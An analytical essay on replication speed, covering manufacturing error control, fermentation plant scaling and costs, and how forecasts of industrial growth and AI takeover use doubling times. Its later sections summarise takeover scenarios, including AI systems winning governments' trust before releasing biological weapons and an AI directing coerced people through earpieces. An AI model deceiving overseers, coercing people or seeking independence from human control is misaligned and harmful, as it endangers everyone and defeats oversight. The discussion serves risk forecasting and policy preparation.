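Scrapping half of all finished machines would waste a lot of work, so industry tests parts before assembly. Suppose a robot has 1,000 essential parts, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being bad. Without testing or repair, only 37% of the robots will work, and the doubling time will rise to 2.7 times its original length. If testing adds 5% to the work of making each robot and catches nearly all the bad parts, the doubling time will rise by only about 5%.

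Chip makers use a similar formula to estimate their yield, which is the share of chips that work:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × chip area)

At 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, a round number for a mature production line, the yield is 90% for a 1-square-centimetre chip and 45% for an 8-square-centimetre chip, about the size of a large AI processor. As with Eigen's instructions, the larger the chip, the fewer defects it can tolerate per square centimetre.

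A 45% yield would be disastrous for whole machines but matters much less for chips. If making chips used 5% of an industry's capacity when every chip worked, a 45% yield would raise the industry's total work by about 6%. Chip makers can also sell some damaged chips with the faulty sections switched off. The same arithmetic applies to misplaced atoms in molecular manufacturing.

Machines that test other machines can make errors too. Von Neumann pointed out that having a second machine watch the first doesn't solve this, because the second also makes errors, and a third watching the second has the same problem. His solution was to run three machines side by side and accept the majority's answer at each step. If each makes one error in 10 billion operations, one machine alone would make about 100 errors in a task of a trillion operations. With three, the chance of even one wrong majority during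 the whole task is about one in 33 million.

This triples the equipment and works only if the machines fail independently. Three copies of the same faulty gauge would all give the same wrong measurement, which is another reason to calibrate gauges against an outside reference.

### Whether accuracy costs speed

Kowald argues that the fastest replicator would not be the most accurate. Better inspection takes time, needs more equipment and rejects more parts, so designers who want speed would accept some errors. The basic argument is sound, but he only sketches the relationship between accuracy and speed and gives no measurements of the extra time, equipment or rejected parts.

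The biological evidence is mixed. Some of the three-letter codes for an amino acid are more common in *E. coli*'s most active genes, and Stikeleather and colleagues found that these favoured codes cause about 18% more errors than the average alternative. Faster reading could explain why they are favoured, but the experiment did not measure speed. For DNA, *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* suggests that evolution balanced the benefits of accuracy against its drawbacks. Tanneur and colleagues describe a rival hypothesis, in which selection pushes error rates as low as it can and the drawbacks of accuracy may play no part.

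Cells copy DNA, which every descendant inherits, much more accurately than they make proteins, which they can break down and replace. A bacterial population can also tolerate losing whole cells, because healthy neighbours divide and replace them within minutes or hours. A power station takes much longer to replace, so industry has more reason to test each part before installing it.

Testing need not slow growth much while doubling takes months. By the formula for construction delays, testing new plant for a week before it starts work would lengthen a doubling time of 253 days to about 258 days, and one of 13 days to about 17. Adding test stations can reduce the wait for a test but not the week that the test itself has to run.

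Exact copying puts a design fault into every machine, and some faults take longer than a week to appear. If a bearing fails only after six months, an industry that doubles every month will have 64 times as many machines with that bearing by the time its owners find out.

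## Why fermentation plants grow far more slowly than the microbes inside them

In industrial fermentation, companies grow bacteria, yeasts and fungi in steel tanks to make amino acids, vitamins, medicines and food protein. The microbes can double in an hour or less, but the tanks take months to build and do not copy themselves.

### One run, from a frozen vial to a full tank

Suppose a company grows *E. coli* in a 200-cubic-metre tank holding 160 cubic metres of broth. The cells start in a frozen vial. If staff tipped the vial straight into the tank, the tank would hold almost no cells for most of a day, so they first grow the cells in a series of progressively larger vessels called a seed train.

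*Techno-economic analysis of the industrial production of a low-cost enzyme* simulated this step for *E. coli* tanks of 50 to 150 cubic metres. The enzyme cost least when the seed culture made up 5% of the main tank's volume. A smaller share occupies the expensive main tank for longer, while a larger one requires more and bigger seed tanks. If every step uses 5%, the volume rises twentyfold each time.

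| Step | Broth | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Thaw the cells and grow them in a flask | 1 litre | 12 hours* |
| First seed tank | 20 litres | 5 hours |
| Second seed tank | 400 litres | 5 hours |
| Third seed tank | 8 cubic metres | 5 hours |
| Main tank | 160 cubic metres | 12 hours |
| Cool, empty, clean, sterilise and refill the main tank | 160 cubic metres | 24 hours* |

The starred times are assumed round numbers, and the others come from the oxygen calculation below. According to FoodNavigator's *Upscaling fermentation is not just more of the same* (2025), an industrial tank can take several hours to cool or empty.

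The seed tanks run while the main tank is processing the previous batch, so the plant can finish a batch every 36 hours. The cells grow for only a third of that time. If the broth ends with 50 grams of dry cells per litre, each batch yields 8 tonnes, which averages 5.3 tonnes a day.

The plant then has to get the cells out of the water. A centrifuge might produce a paste that is one quarter solids, which leaves 24 tonnes of water for a dryer to evaporate from each batch. *A Competitive Analysis of the Biomanufacturing Strategic Landscape and Technology Stack* (Fluegel, 2026) describes this recovery stage as a main bottleneck and a large part of a plant's initial cost.

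Other runs take longer. Crater, Galleher and Lievense (2017), in *Consultancy on Large-Scale Submerged Aerobic Cultivation Process Design*, advised NREL on growing oily yeast for fuel in much larger tanks. In their example, growing one flask into an 80-cubic-metre seed culture takes 20 doublings, or 46 hours at their recommended growth rate of 0.3 per hour. In a 10,000-litre yeast run described in *Exometabolome analysis reveals hypoxia at the up-scaling*, operators fed the main culture for 80 hours because the yeast had to make a drug as well as more yeast.

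### How oxygen turns exponential growth into linear growth

Cells that burn sugar need oxygen, and water holds very little of it. Broth in contact with air contains about 7 grams per cubic metre, so the plant has to keep blowing air in at the bottom of the tank. Chemical Engineering's *Mass transfer in fermentation scaleup* gives the standard formula for how quickly oxygen passes from the bubbles into the broth:

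oxygen supplied = k × a × (C_bubble − C_liquid)

Here k measures how easily oxygen crosses the surface of a bubble, a is the total surface of the bubbles, and the two Cs are the oxygen concentrations in the bubbles and the broth. The cells use oxygen at this rate:

oxygen used = λ × X / Y

where X is the mass of cells per cubic metre and Y is the mass of new cells that each gram of oxygen supports. Oxygen use rises with the number of cells, but the supply has a maximum, S. Setting the two equal gives the density at which exponential growth has to stop:

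X = Y × S / λ

After that, the culture gains the same mass every hour, Y × S, however many cells it contains. Algae in a pond slow down in the same way once they absorb all the light.

Crater and colleagues recommend a peak oxygen use of 150 moles (4.8 kilograms) per cubic metre per hour for seed tanks of 200 cubic metres, which is about as much as a simple bubble column can supply. Blowing in more air helps only up to a point, because bubbles rise at a speed that depends on their size and the liquid. With too much air, the gas starts to carry broth out of the top.

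We assume each gram of oxygen supports one gram of dry cells, a round figure for bacteria growing on sugar. The next table shows how two kinds of bacteria would grow in the 200-cubic-metre tank from a starting density of 0.8 grams per litre, based on their doubling times on glucose and salts.

| | *E. coli* | *V. natriegens* |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time with enough oxygen | 55 minutes | 21 minutes |
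| Density at which oxygen runs short | 6.3 grams per litre | 2.4 grams per litre |
| Time to reach that density | 2.7 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Time from there to 50 grams per litre | 9.1 hours | 9.9 hours |
| Total | 11.8 hours | 10.5 hours |

*V. natriegens* can double more than twice as fast, yet it reaches 50 grams per litre only 80 minutes sooner. The last doubling, from 25 to 50 grams per litre, takes 5.2 hours for both.

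Operators add the sugar gradually so that the cells never need more oxygen than the tank can supply. *Changes in Oxygen Availability during Glucose-Limited Chemostat Cultivations of Penicillium chrysogenum* notes that most industrial fermentations work this way, and that large tanks take tens to hundreds of seconds to mix. At full demand, the cells would use up the dissolved oxygen in about five seconds, so some cells run short even when the tank as a whole has enough.

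### Why more oxygen would not be enough

Pure oxygen or higher pressure would raise the limit, but the cells would then give off more heat. Crater and colleagues use 460 kilojoules of heat per mole of oxygen. At 150 moles of oxygen per cubic metre an hour, the broth in the 200-cubic-metre tank would release 3.1 megawatts. Without cooling, it would warm by about 16 °C an hour, which would soon kill the cells.

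The simplest way to remove the heat is to run cold water around the outside of the tank. A tank four times as tall as it is wide would have about 160 square metres of wall in contact with the broth. At a typical heat transfer rate of half a kilowatt per square metre for each degree of difference between the broth and the water, the water would have to be 38 °C colder than the broth. *E. coli* grows best at about 37 °C, so the water would have to be at about −1 °C, which is below its freezing point.

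Engineers therefore put cooling coils inside the tank or pump the broth through a heat exchanger outside it. Both give contaminating microbes more ways to get in. Larger tanks are harder to cool because their heat output grows faster than their wall area, just as the needs of a larger *E. coli* cell grow faster than its membrane.

The largest aerated tanks that Crater and colleagues knew of in 2017 held 1,000 cubic metres, a size companies were already using in the 1970s. Crater and colleagues thought 2,000 cubic metres feasible, but there may be little reason to build tanks that large. Humbird, Davis and McMillan, in *Aeration costs in stirred-tank and bubble column bioreactors*, found that supplying oxygen gets much cheaper as tank size increases from 200 to 500 cubic metres, but only slightly cheaper from 500 to 1,000. To expand capacity much further, a company has to build more tanks.

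### How long a plant takes to make its own mass and repay its cost

A centimetre-thick steel shell for a 200-cubic-metre tank would weigh about 18 tonnes. The other masses in this table are rough guesses, since plants differ a great deal.

| What counts as the machine | Mass per tank | Time to make that mass in dry cells |
|---|---|---|
| Steel shell | 18 tonnes | 3.5 days |
| All the equipment | 100 tonnes | 19 days |
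| Equipment, foundations and buildings | 1,000 tonnes | 6 months |

The equipment does well by this measure, making its own mass several times faster than an aluminium cell or a machining centre does. But its product is bacteria, which can't be used to build another tank, so the plant's closure is zero for every part except the bacterial cells.

A plant can shorten these times by skipping most of the cleaning. In fill-and-draw operation, staff remove most of the culture and leave the rest to seed the next batch. Crater and colleagues recommend at least five cycles in a row. If the tank could always run at its oxygen limit, it would make 18 tonnes a day instead of 5.3. Repeated cycles increase the risk that contaminants or faulty mutants take over, because they have longer to grow.

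Money gives a longer time. Crater and colleagues had quotes of $2.0–2.2 million for a 660-cubic-metre bubble tank and multiplied equipment prices by 2.6 to cover installation. Cost usually rises with volume to the power of 0.6, a rule that *Food for Thoughts for Prospective Biomanufacturing* illustrates with equipment 1,000 times larger that costs only about 63 times as much. Together these give the following costs:

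| Tank | Installed cost | Cost per cubic metre |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cubic metres | $2.7 million | $13,000 |
| 660 cubic metres | $5.5 million | $8,300 |
| 2,000 cubic metres | $10.6 million | $5,300 |

These figures leave out the air compressors, seed tanks, cooling towers and dryers. If a complete plant costs four times as much as its main tank, a plant with one 200-cubic-metre tank costs about $10.7 million. If it ran 330 days a year and sold its cells at $2 a kilogram, it would bring in $3.5 million a year, enough to repay its cost in three years. If sugar, power and wages took 80% of that revenue, repayment would take 15 years.

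*China's Biomanufacturing Boom* (van der Kley and Morton, 2026) reports a rule of thumb from companies in China that a plant costs about as many yuan there as it costs dollars in the United States, or roughly a seventh as much. At that price, revenue would cover the cost of a plant in five months, and the remaining 20% of revenue would cover it in a little over two years. The companies have an interest in attracting customers, but their estimate suggests that much of the American cost does not come from physical limits.

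### How fast capacity has grown

World fermentation capacity is hard to measure. BCC Research put it at 360,000 to 370,000 cubic metres in a market report with forecasts to 2004, and expected little growth. Even if the total has risen tenfold since then, it has doubled only about every seven or eight years.

More recent figures give only China's share or cover only some plants. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, cited government figures that China makes over 70% of the world's fermentation products. Fluegel reports estimates that Chinese companies control up to 70% of capacity, but warns of major gaps in the data. Van der Kley and Morton tried to trace the 70% capacity figure and found that the sources cited one another. Synonym's database (2023) covered plants totalling only 30,000 cubic metres, less than a tenth of BCC's world total from two decades earlier. These figures don't give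 a reliable growth rate for the past decade.

Growth is easier to follow for individual products, such as mycoprotein, a food made from fungus. Its largest producer, in Britain, can make over 67,000 tonnes a year. Van der Kley and Morton report that two Chinese companies were each due to open a 20,000-tonne plant in June 2026, one of them replacing a 1,200-tonne operation. These openings would raise the three companies' combined capacity by more than half in a month. That rate is unlikely to continue, because it comes from two large projects in a small market.

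Construction times are better evidence of the physical limit. The Chinese company More Meat started building a fermentation plant in mid-2025 and made its first commercial runs about a year later, in June 2026. *High tech solutions*, by ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, estimates that large microbial protein plants take two years to build, or seven to eight months with fast construction methods.

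### Whether weak demand explains the slow growth

Nobody wants more tanks for some products, so growth of a few per cent a year is weak evidence of how fast tanks could multiply. Chinese vitamin C producers slowed or stopped their plants in 2025 because they had too much capacity. In Europe, the price of feed-grade lysine, an amino acid, fell from about €3.6 a kilogram in January 2022 to €1 in November 2025, according to van der Kley and Morton. A plant selling at the lower price would take 3.6 times as long to earn revenue equal to its cost.

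Newer products have trouble raising money. GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) counted $357 million of investment in fermented alternatives to meat, eggs and dairy in 2025. Even if companies spent it all on construction, that would pay for only 33 of the single-tank plants described above, at $10.7 million each. GFI also found that few consumers had heard of these products. Other obstacles, according to *Closing the Loop with Gates*, are differing national rules and a shortage of people who understand both biology and chemical engineering.

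Large tanks are also in short supply. Synonym found that more than half of the searches in its database were for tanks above 20,000 litres, which only a fifth of the listed plants had. Fluegel considers existing capacity a major short-term constraint on production because new tanks are expensive and slow to install. An idle vitamin plant cannot meet this demand immediately. For example, the Portuguese company NXW gave its process for making algal protein to a Chinese vitamin C producer in December 2025, and the partners did not complete a trial run in a six-tonne tank until May 2026.

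The industry's slow overall growth is poor evidence of a physical limit, because demand, finance and permits could account for most of it. The year More Meat needed for its plant is better evidence, since the company wanted it and had the money. Even without those obstacles, the number of tanks could not double anywhere near as fast as the bacteria.

### What robots could speed up

Most of the time needed to build these tanks goes into foundations, welding, pipework and testing. Steel supply is not the obstacle, since an electric furnace that makes 120 tonnes an hour could supply the shells for six 200-cubic-metre tanks every hour. Robots might build the tanks faster than people do, but Fluegel notes that companies usually build the largest ones on site, each to its own design, which limits how much a central factory can speed up their construction.

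Robots working around the clock could cut the wait from a year to less than a month if they built a fermentation plant in the two to three weeks that Binder assumes for most factories in his solar economy. But the number of tanks would not double every three weeks, because the steel mills, machine shops and power stations that supply the builders would also have to double. With present methods, an automated economy would take about a year to double them.

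Faster microbes would barely increase the rate at which fermentation plants multiply. Cells take about 12 hours to fill a new tank. If they could fill it instantly, each new plant would deliver its first batch half a day earlier, but the next plant would take just as long to build. In a system with both fast and slow parts, the slowest part that must also be copied limits how quickly the whole system can replicate.

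### When the container is cheap

Some drug makers grow cells in sterile, single-use plastic bags instead of steel tanks. A 5,000-litre bag made of film a third of a millimetre thick would weigh about 5 kilograms, and 32 of them would hold as much broth as the 200-cubic-metre tank. Fluegel writes that such bags rarely exceed 5,000 litres and that companies use them almost entirely for animal cells, which grow slowly and need much less oxygen than bacteria. Bags for bacteria would still need steel frames, compressed air and powerful cooling.

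Open ponds need even less equipment. A plastic pond liner half a millimetre thick weighs about 480 grams per square metre. At the yield of Krishnan and colleagues' Arizona ponds, algae would produce that mass in 15 days. A small amount of machinery can also stock a large area. In *Heterotrophy as a tool to overcome the long and costly autotrophic scale-up*, growers fed *Chlorella* sugar in a 5,000-litre tank until it reached about 120 grams per litre, then used it to seed eight sunlit reactors of 100 cubic metres each. If one batch supplied them all, 600 kilograms of algae started 800 cubic metres of culture.

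These examples show that microbial production does not always expand slowly. A company that can grow its product in lined open ponds can expand as fast as it can dig them, until it runs short of land, water or buyers. But the hardier species that survive in such ponds do not make most of the products made in steel tanks.

Cheap containers also make the sugar supply the next limit on growth. Most industrial microbes eat refined sugar from maize or sugarcane. At 2 kilograms of sugar per kilogram of dry cells, the 200-cubic-metre tank would use about 3,500 tonnes of sugar a year. If a hectare of maize yields 7 tonnes of sugar, supplying the tank would take 500 hectares. Bags could replace the tank within days, but a maize crop takes about four months to ripen.

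## How forecasts of industrial growth and AI takeover use these figures

Most forecasts of an industrial explosion start from economic data, then use the replication rates of organisms to judge how much faster growth could eventually become. Forecasts of AI takeover also depend on doubling times, because an AI system that replaced humanity would need an industry that could run without people.

### Forethought's learning curve

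Davidson and Hadshar's calculation for Forethought combines a starting doubling time, a limit on total growth, and a rule for how growth speeds up. They start at one year, based on the output of today's factories and the payback time of robots, but the appendix that gives this figure ends by putting the first doublings at "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong, and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

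The rule comes from learning curves. In many industries, costs fall by a steady proportion each time total production doubles. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Let n be the number of production doublings that halve the cost, T₀ the starting doubling time, and G the factor by which the stock has grown. The new doubling time is then:

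T = T₀ × G^(−1/n)

Forethought uses values of n from 1 to 5. Because the doubling time keeps falling, the total time needed to grow by a factor G is:

time = (T₀ × n / 0.693) × (1 − G^(−1/n))

The table starts from a doubling time of one year. Forethought's own calculation covers billionfold growth, which is how much it thinks the number of humanoid robots could grow. Its estimate of how much world energy use could grow is closer to a thousandfold.

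| Doublings that halve the cost | Doubling time after thousandfold growth | Doubling time after billionfold growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (robots, by one estimate) | 9 hours | 0.03 seconds | 1.4 years |
| 3 (the whole economy) | 5 weeks | 9 hours | 3.9 years |
| 5 (Forethought's slow case) | 3 months | 6 days | 5.4 years |
| 10 (the slowest energy industries) | 6 months | 7 weeks | 7.2 years |
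| No learning | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |

The evidence for these curves is uneven. The robot figure comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that did not provide its raw data. The figure for the whole economy measures research spending, not units produced, so Forethought has to assume that robot research doubles whenever the robot stock does. The studies Forethought cites also give values of up to 10 for energy, chemicals and farming, beyond the range it uses. Power supply is the slowest part of Binder's automated economy to reproduce, so the fourth row may be a better guide than the first.

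The curve also needs a stopping point, because under the second formula with n at 3, the stock becomes infinite after 4.3 years. Forethought uses animals to judge where the acceleration might end. The doubling time might fall to days if machines can reproduce as fast as fruit flies, or to about six weeks if they can only match rats.

The choice of animal used to set the minimum doubling time makes little difference to the forecast dates if growth speeds up along the middle curve until it reaches that minimum, then continues at that pace.

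| Minimum doubling time | Time to grow a billionfold |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 years |
| 2 days (fruit fly) | 4.3 years |
| 16 days (Binder's long-distance solar grid) | 4.9 years |
| 6 weeks (rat) | 6.2 years |
| 1 year (no acceleration) | 30 years |

The first few doublings take most of the time, before any of these limits apply. The limits based on the fly and the solar grid do not change the time needed for thousandfold growth, and the one based on the rat adds less than a week. But if the first doubling took three years instead of one, thousandfold growth along the middle curve would take nearly 12 years instead of four. Forethought's contradictory statements about the first doubling therefore matter far more than its choice between the fly and the rat as a limit.

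A reader of the note asked whether superintelligent AI would learn faster from each robot it built, making the curve steeper. A co-author replied in the comments on Forethought's post that they expected a single jump instead. If such an AI learned ten times as much per robot, it could reach monthly doublings with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, but each later doubling would bring the usual improvement. With n at 3, the jump would shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2.2. The reader then asked whether a robot factory run by ten-year-olds would likewise suffer only a single setback, but there is no data on either case.

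### What other forecasters take from biology

Shulman's forecast of doublings within months relies mainly on payback times. For example, the chip maker TSMC had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 and revenue of about $70 billion, so its plant and equipment were worth about 17 months of revenue. He argues that AI labour would be valuable enough for buyers to pay much higher chip prices, which could fund faster expansion. The introduction to his interview with 80,000 Hours relies more on biology, suggesting that doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate because some complex organisms copy themselves in days.

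Binder's estimate of yearly doubling uses no biology. In his summary for general readers, he also assumes no new science and no superintelligence. He mentions algae only when discussing more advanced energy technology, mainly to reject them as a model.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of evidence. In its scenario, superintelligent AI systems direct the building of factories in special economic zones in the United States and China. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. An economy of this kind would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster.

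An appendix to *AI 2027* uses a car factory to explain the one-year figure. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. Judging by its floor area and the weight of the Empire State Building, the plant weighs about 600,000 tons, so it makes its own weight in cars in under five months. This comparison leaves out closure, since the plant buys materials and many finished parts from suppliers, and its cars cannot build another plant.

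The appendix then moves to plants and insects that double in weeks, and finally to an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Other organisms would eat the alga and turn it into materials for floating factories. The two-month figure is arithmetically plausible. If one cell weighs 10 trillionths of a gram, its descendants need about 92 doublings, or 46 days, to cover the oceans with 100 grams per square metre. Crowding and nutrient shortages would slow them well before that. Kokotajlo and his co-authors present the alga as a later possibility, not as the basis for the scenario's growth rate.

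The plot seems to need growth faster than yearly doubling. The robot economy fills its zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, little more than a year after it starts making a million robots a month. At one doubling a year, it would grow to only slightly more than twice its size in that time.

Current robot production is also far below a million a month. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. The supply of precision gearing limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, though Epoch expects this limit to rise. A million robots a month would be 24 times the limit. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a podcast summary, Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to close such gaps by converting existing factories, starting with car plants, and to create a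 robot economy within months. Conversion could increase production rapidly at first, but the number of car factories available to convert is limited.

Later updates changed the dates more than the growth rate. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. That forecast covers how fast AI improves AI and does not estimate how fast factories can copy themselves.

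The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with this delay, the economy roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. After ten years at that rate, the economy would be about a thousand times larger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on biology most heavily. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes algae as solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in less than a day. It calls ribosomes general-purpose factories and treats living things as a minimum for what technology could achieve. It gives no date or industrial doubling time, and treats the time needed to invent such machines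 as a separate question.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent designers to improve on cells, partly because weak forces hold folded proteins together, while diamond has strong bonds throughout. This is a good argument for stronger materials, but it doesn't show that machines made from them would copy themselves faster. A ribosome's speed depends on how quickly it can add the right amino acid, not on how strong the finished protein is.

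### Why doubling time matters for takeover

An AI system that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because people run the power stations, mines and chip plants it depends on. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep growing without human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates the idea with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. She argues that an AI would seem to need self-sufficiency to wipe out humanity, and thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

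Lee and Forethought disagree less about doubling time than it would appear from these numbers. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Growing from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes ten doublings, so his estimate implies a doubling every one to two years, which is close to Forethought's starting figure. Lee's forecast is later mainly because he doubts that a good enough robot will exist soon. Today's robots lack the touch and durability of a human body, and he expects people to still be needed for the last 1% of many jobs. AI systems might also lack practical knowledge that chip workers have never written down.

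Once suitable machines exist, their doubling time sets how long people have to notice the change and respond. It also sets how much a head start is worth:

advantage = 2^(head start / doubling time)

Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. With shorter doubling times, much smaller leads become decisive.

| Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold | Advantage from a 30-day lead |
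|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 6% |
| 6 weeks | 14 months | 64% |
| 10 days | 100 days | 8 times |
| 1 day | 10 days | A billion times, if resources allowed |

With yearly doublings, governments would have several years to inspect factories, pass laws and negotiate treaties while the new industry grew. With ten-day doublings, an industry could go from 0.1% of the world's production capacity to equalling all the rest in the time a legislature might take to hold hearings. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a transition lasting two years instead of 20 would make a huge difference to people's ability to respond. He therefore wants governments to prepare, for example by setting up ways to track advanced chips. He considers AI takeover a serious risk but not the most likely outcome.

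Slow doubling would not rule out a takeover. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems first win the trust of governments, then use the human economy to build an economy of their own. They wait until mid-2030 to release biological weapons, partly because they value certainty over speed. Cotra and Lee discuss an AI that keeps some people alive to do physical work, giving them instructions through earpieces. Such an AI might not have to wait for robots to multiply. Cotra thinks that once an AI needed only thousands of people, a takeover could depend on a small number who were coerced or willing. Lee thinks thousands would be too few and suggests tens of millions, though he is unsure of the number.

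### Weighing an existence proof against industrial data

A forecaster needs organisms as evidence of what is possible and industrial data as evidence of what people can already build. Neither shows how long it will take to design a machine that replicates as fast as an organism, so the forecaster has to estimate that separately.

The delay before a faster replicator is invented can matter far more than its speed. Suppose that automated industry doubles every year until someone invents machinery that doubles every ten days and can take over from the existing stock at once. If the invention comes after five years, industry has already grown 32-fold, and the other five doublings needed for thousandfold growth take 50 days. If the new machinery doubled every day instead, those doublings would take five days, and industry would reach thousandfold growth about six weeks sooner. Inventing the machinery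 a year later would delay thousandfold growth by nearly a year.

A new replicator would probably start small, which makes its doubling time more important. Growing from 1 kilogram to a million tonnes takes 30 doublings, or 300 days if each doubling takes ten days and 30 days if each takes one. This nine-month difference is still small if nobody knows whether designing the replicator will take two years or 40.

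Past examples give some idea of how long such delays can be. Birds showed that flight was possible, yet inventors spent centuries trying to fly. Lee adds that engineers still cannot build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency and its ability to land on a branch. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a more encouraging example. In 1959 Richard Feynman used DNA and simple physics to argue that a cube an eighth of a millimetre wide could hold every book ever written, about a million billion bits. A modern memory card holds 17.6 trillion bits in an element 0.6 millimetres wide. They conclude that technology has come within a factor of a thousand of Feynman's estimate. But the element is also larger than Feynman's cube. If it is a cube too, it stores about 6,000 times less per unit of volume than he estimated was possible more than 60 years ago.

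Advanced AI could shorten the wait considerably. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent systems could think at least 10,000 times faster than people and that physical experiments probably wouldn't slow them much. But faster thinking cannot shorten the tests themselves, and tests cannot run at the same time if each depends on the result of the last. Fast replicators are quicker to test, because a copying fault can show up within days in a machine that copies itself in a day. Slow wear and rare failures would still take longer to find.

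Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether superintelligent AI could quickly develop tiny biological or mechanical replicators. Cotra finds it hard to give this a very low probability, while Lee thinks it could require a new approach that takes decades. Flies prove that fast replication is possible, but we can't infer from how fast they reproduce whether a mechanical equivalent is two years away or 200.

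Past data can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated that progress most. This is a good reason not to assume a long design delay just because past inventions had one. It is weaker evidence about factory construction, because the forecasts were about AI.

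Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI abilities are growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5%, at which the economy would double every 14 to 18 years. Their forecast covers the value of everything an economy produces, including services, whereas Binder calculates the fastest possible growth in physical output if machines did all the work. Both could be right if automation comes late, or if owners reinvest much less than they could.

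Averaging such different cases produces a misleading forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to yearly doublings and a 10% chance to ten-day doublings that stop after thousandfold growth. The expected growth after a year is about a hundredfold, but industry will have grown either twofold or a thousandfold. A government deciding how quickly it must be able to act needs both cases and their probabilities.

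Those probabilities should change as evidence comes in. For the robot route, Cotra and Lee would watch the number, cost and repair needs of humanoid robots, and improvements in their hands. Cotra also wants researchers to map every step of AI production and count how many people it still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. For the biological route, the most informative evidence would be a designed replicator that makes its own working parts from simple feedstock and whose copies can do the same.
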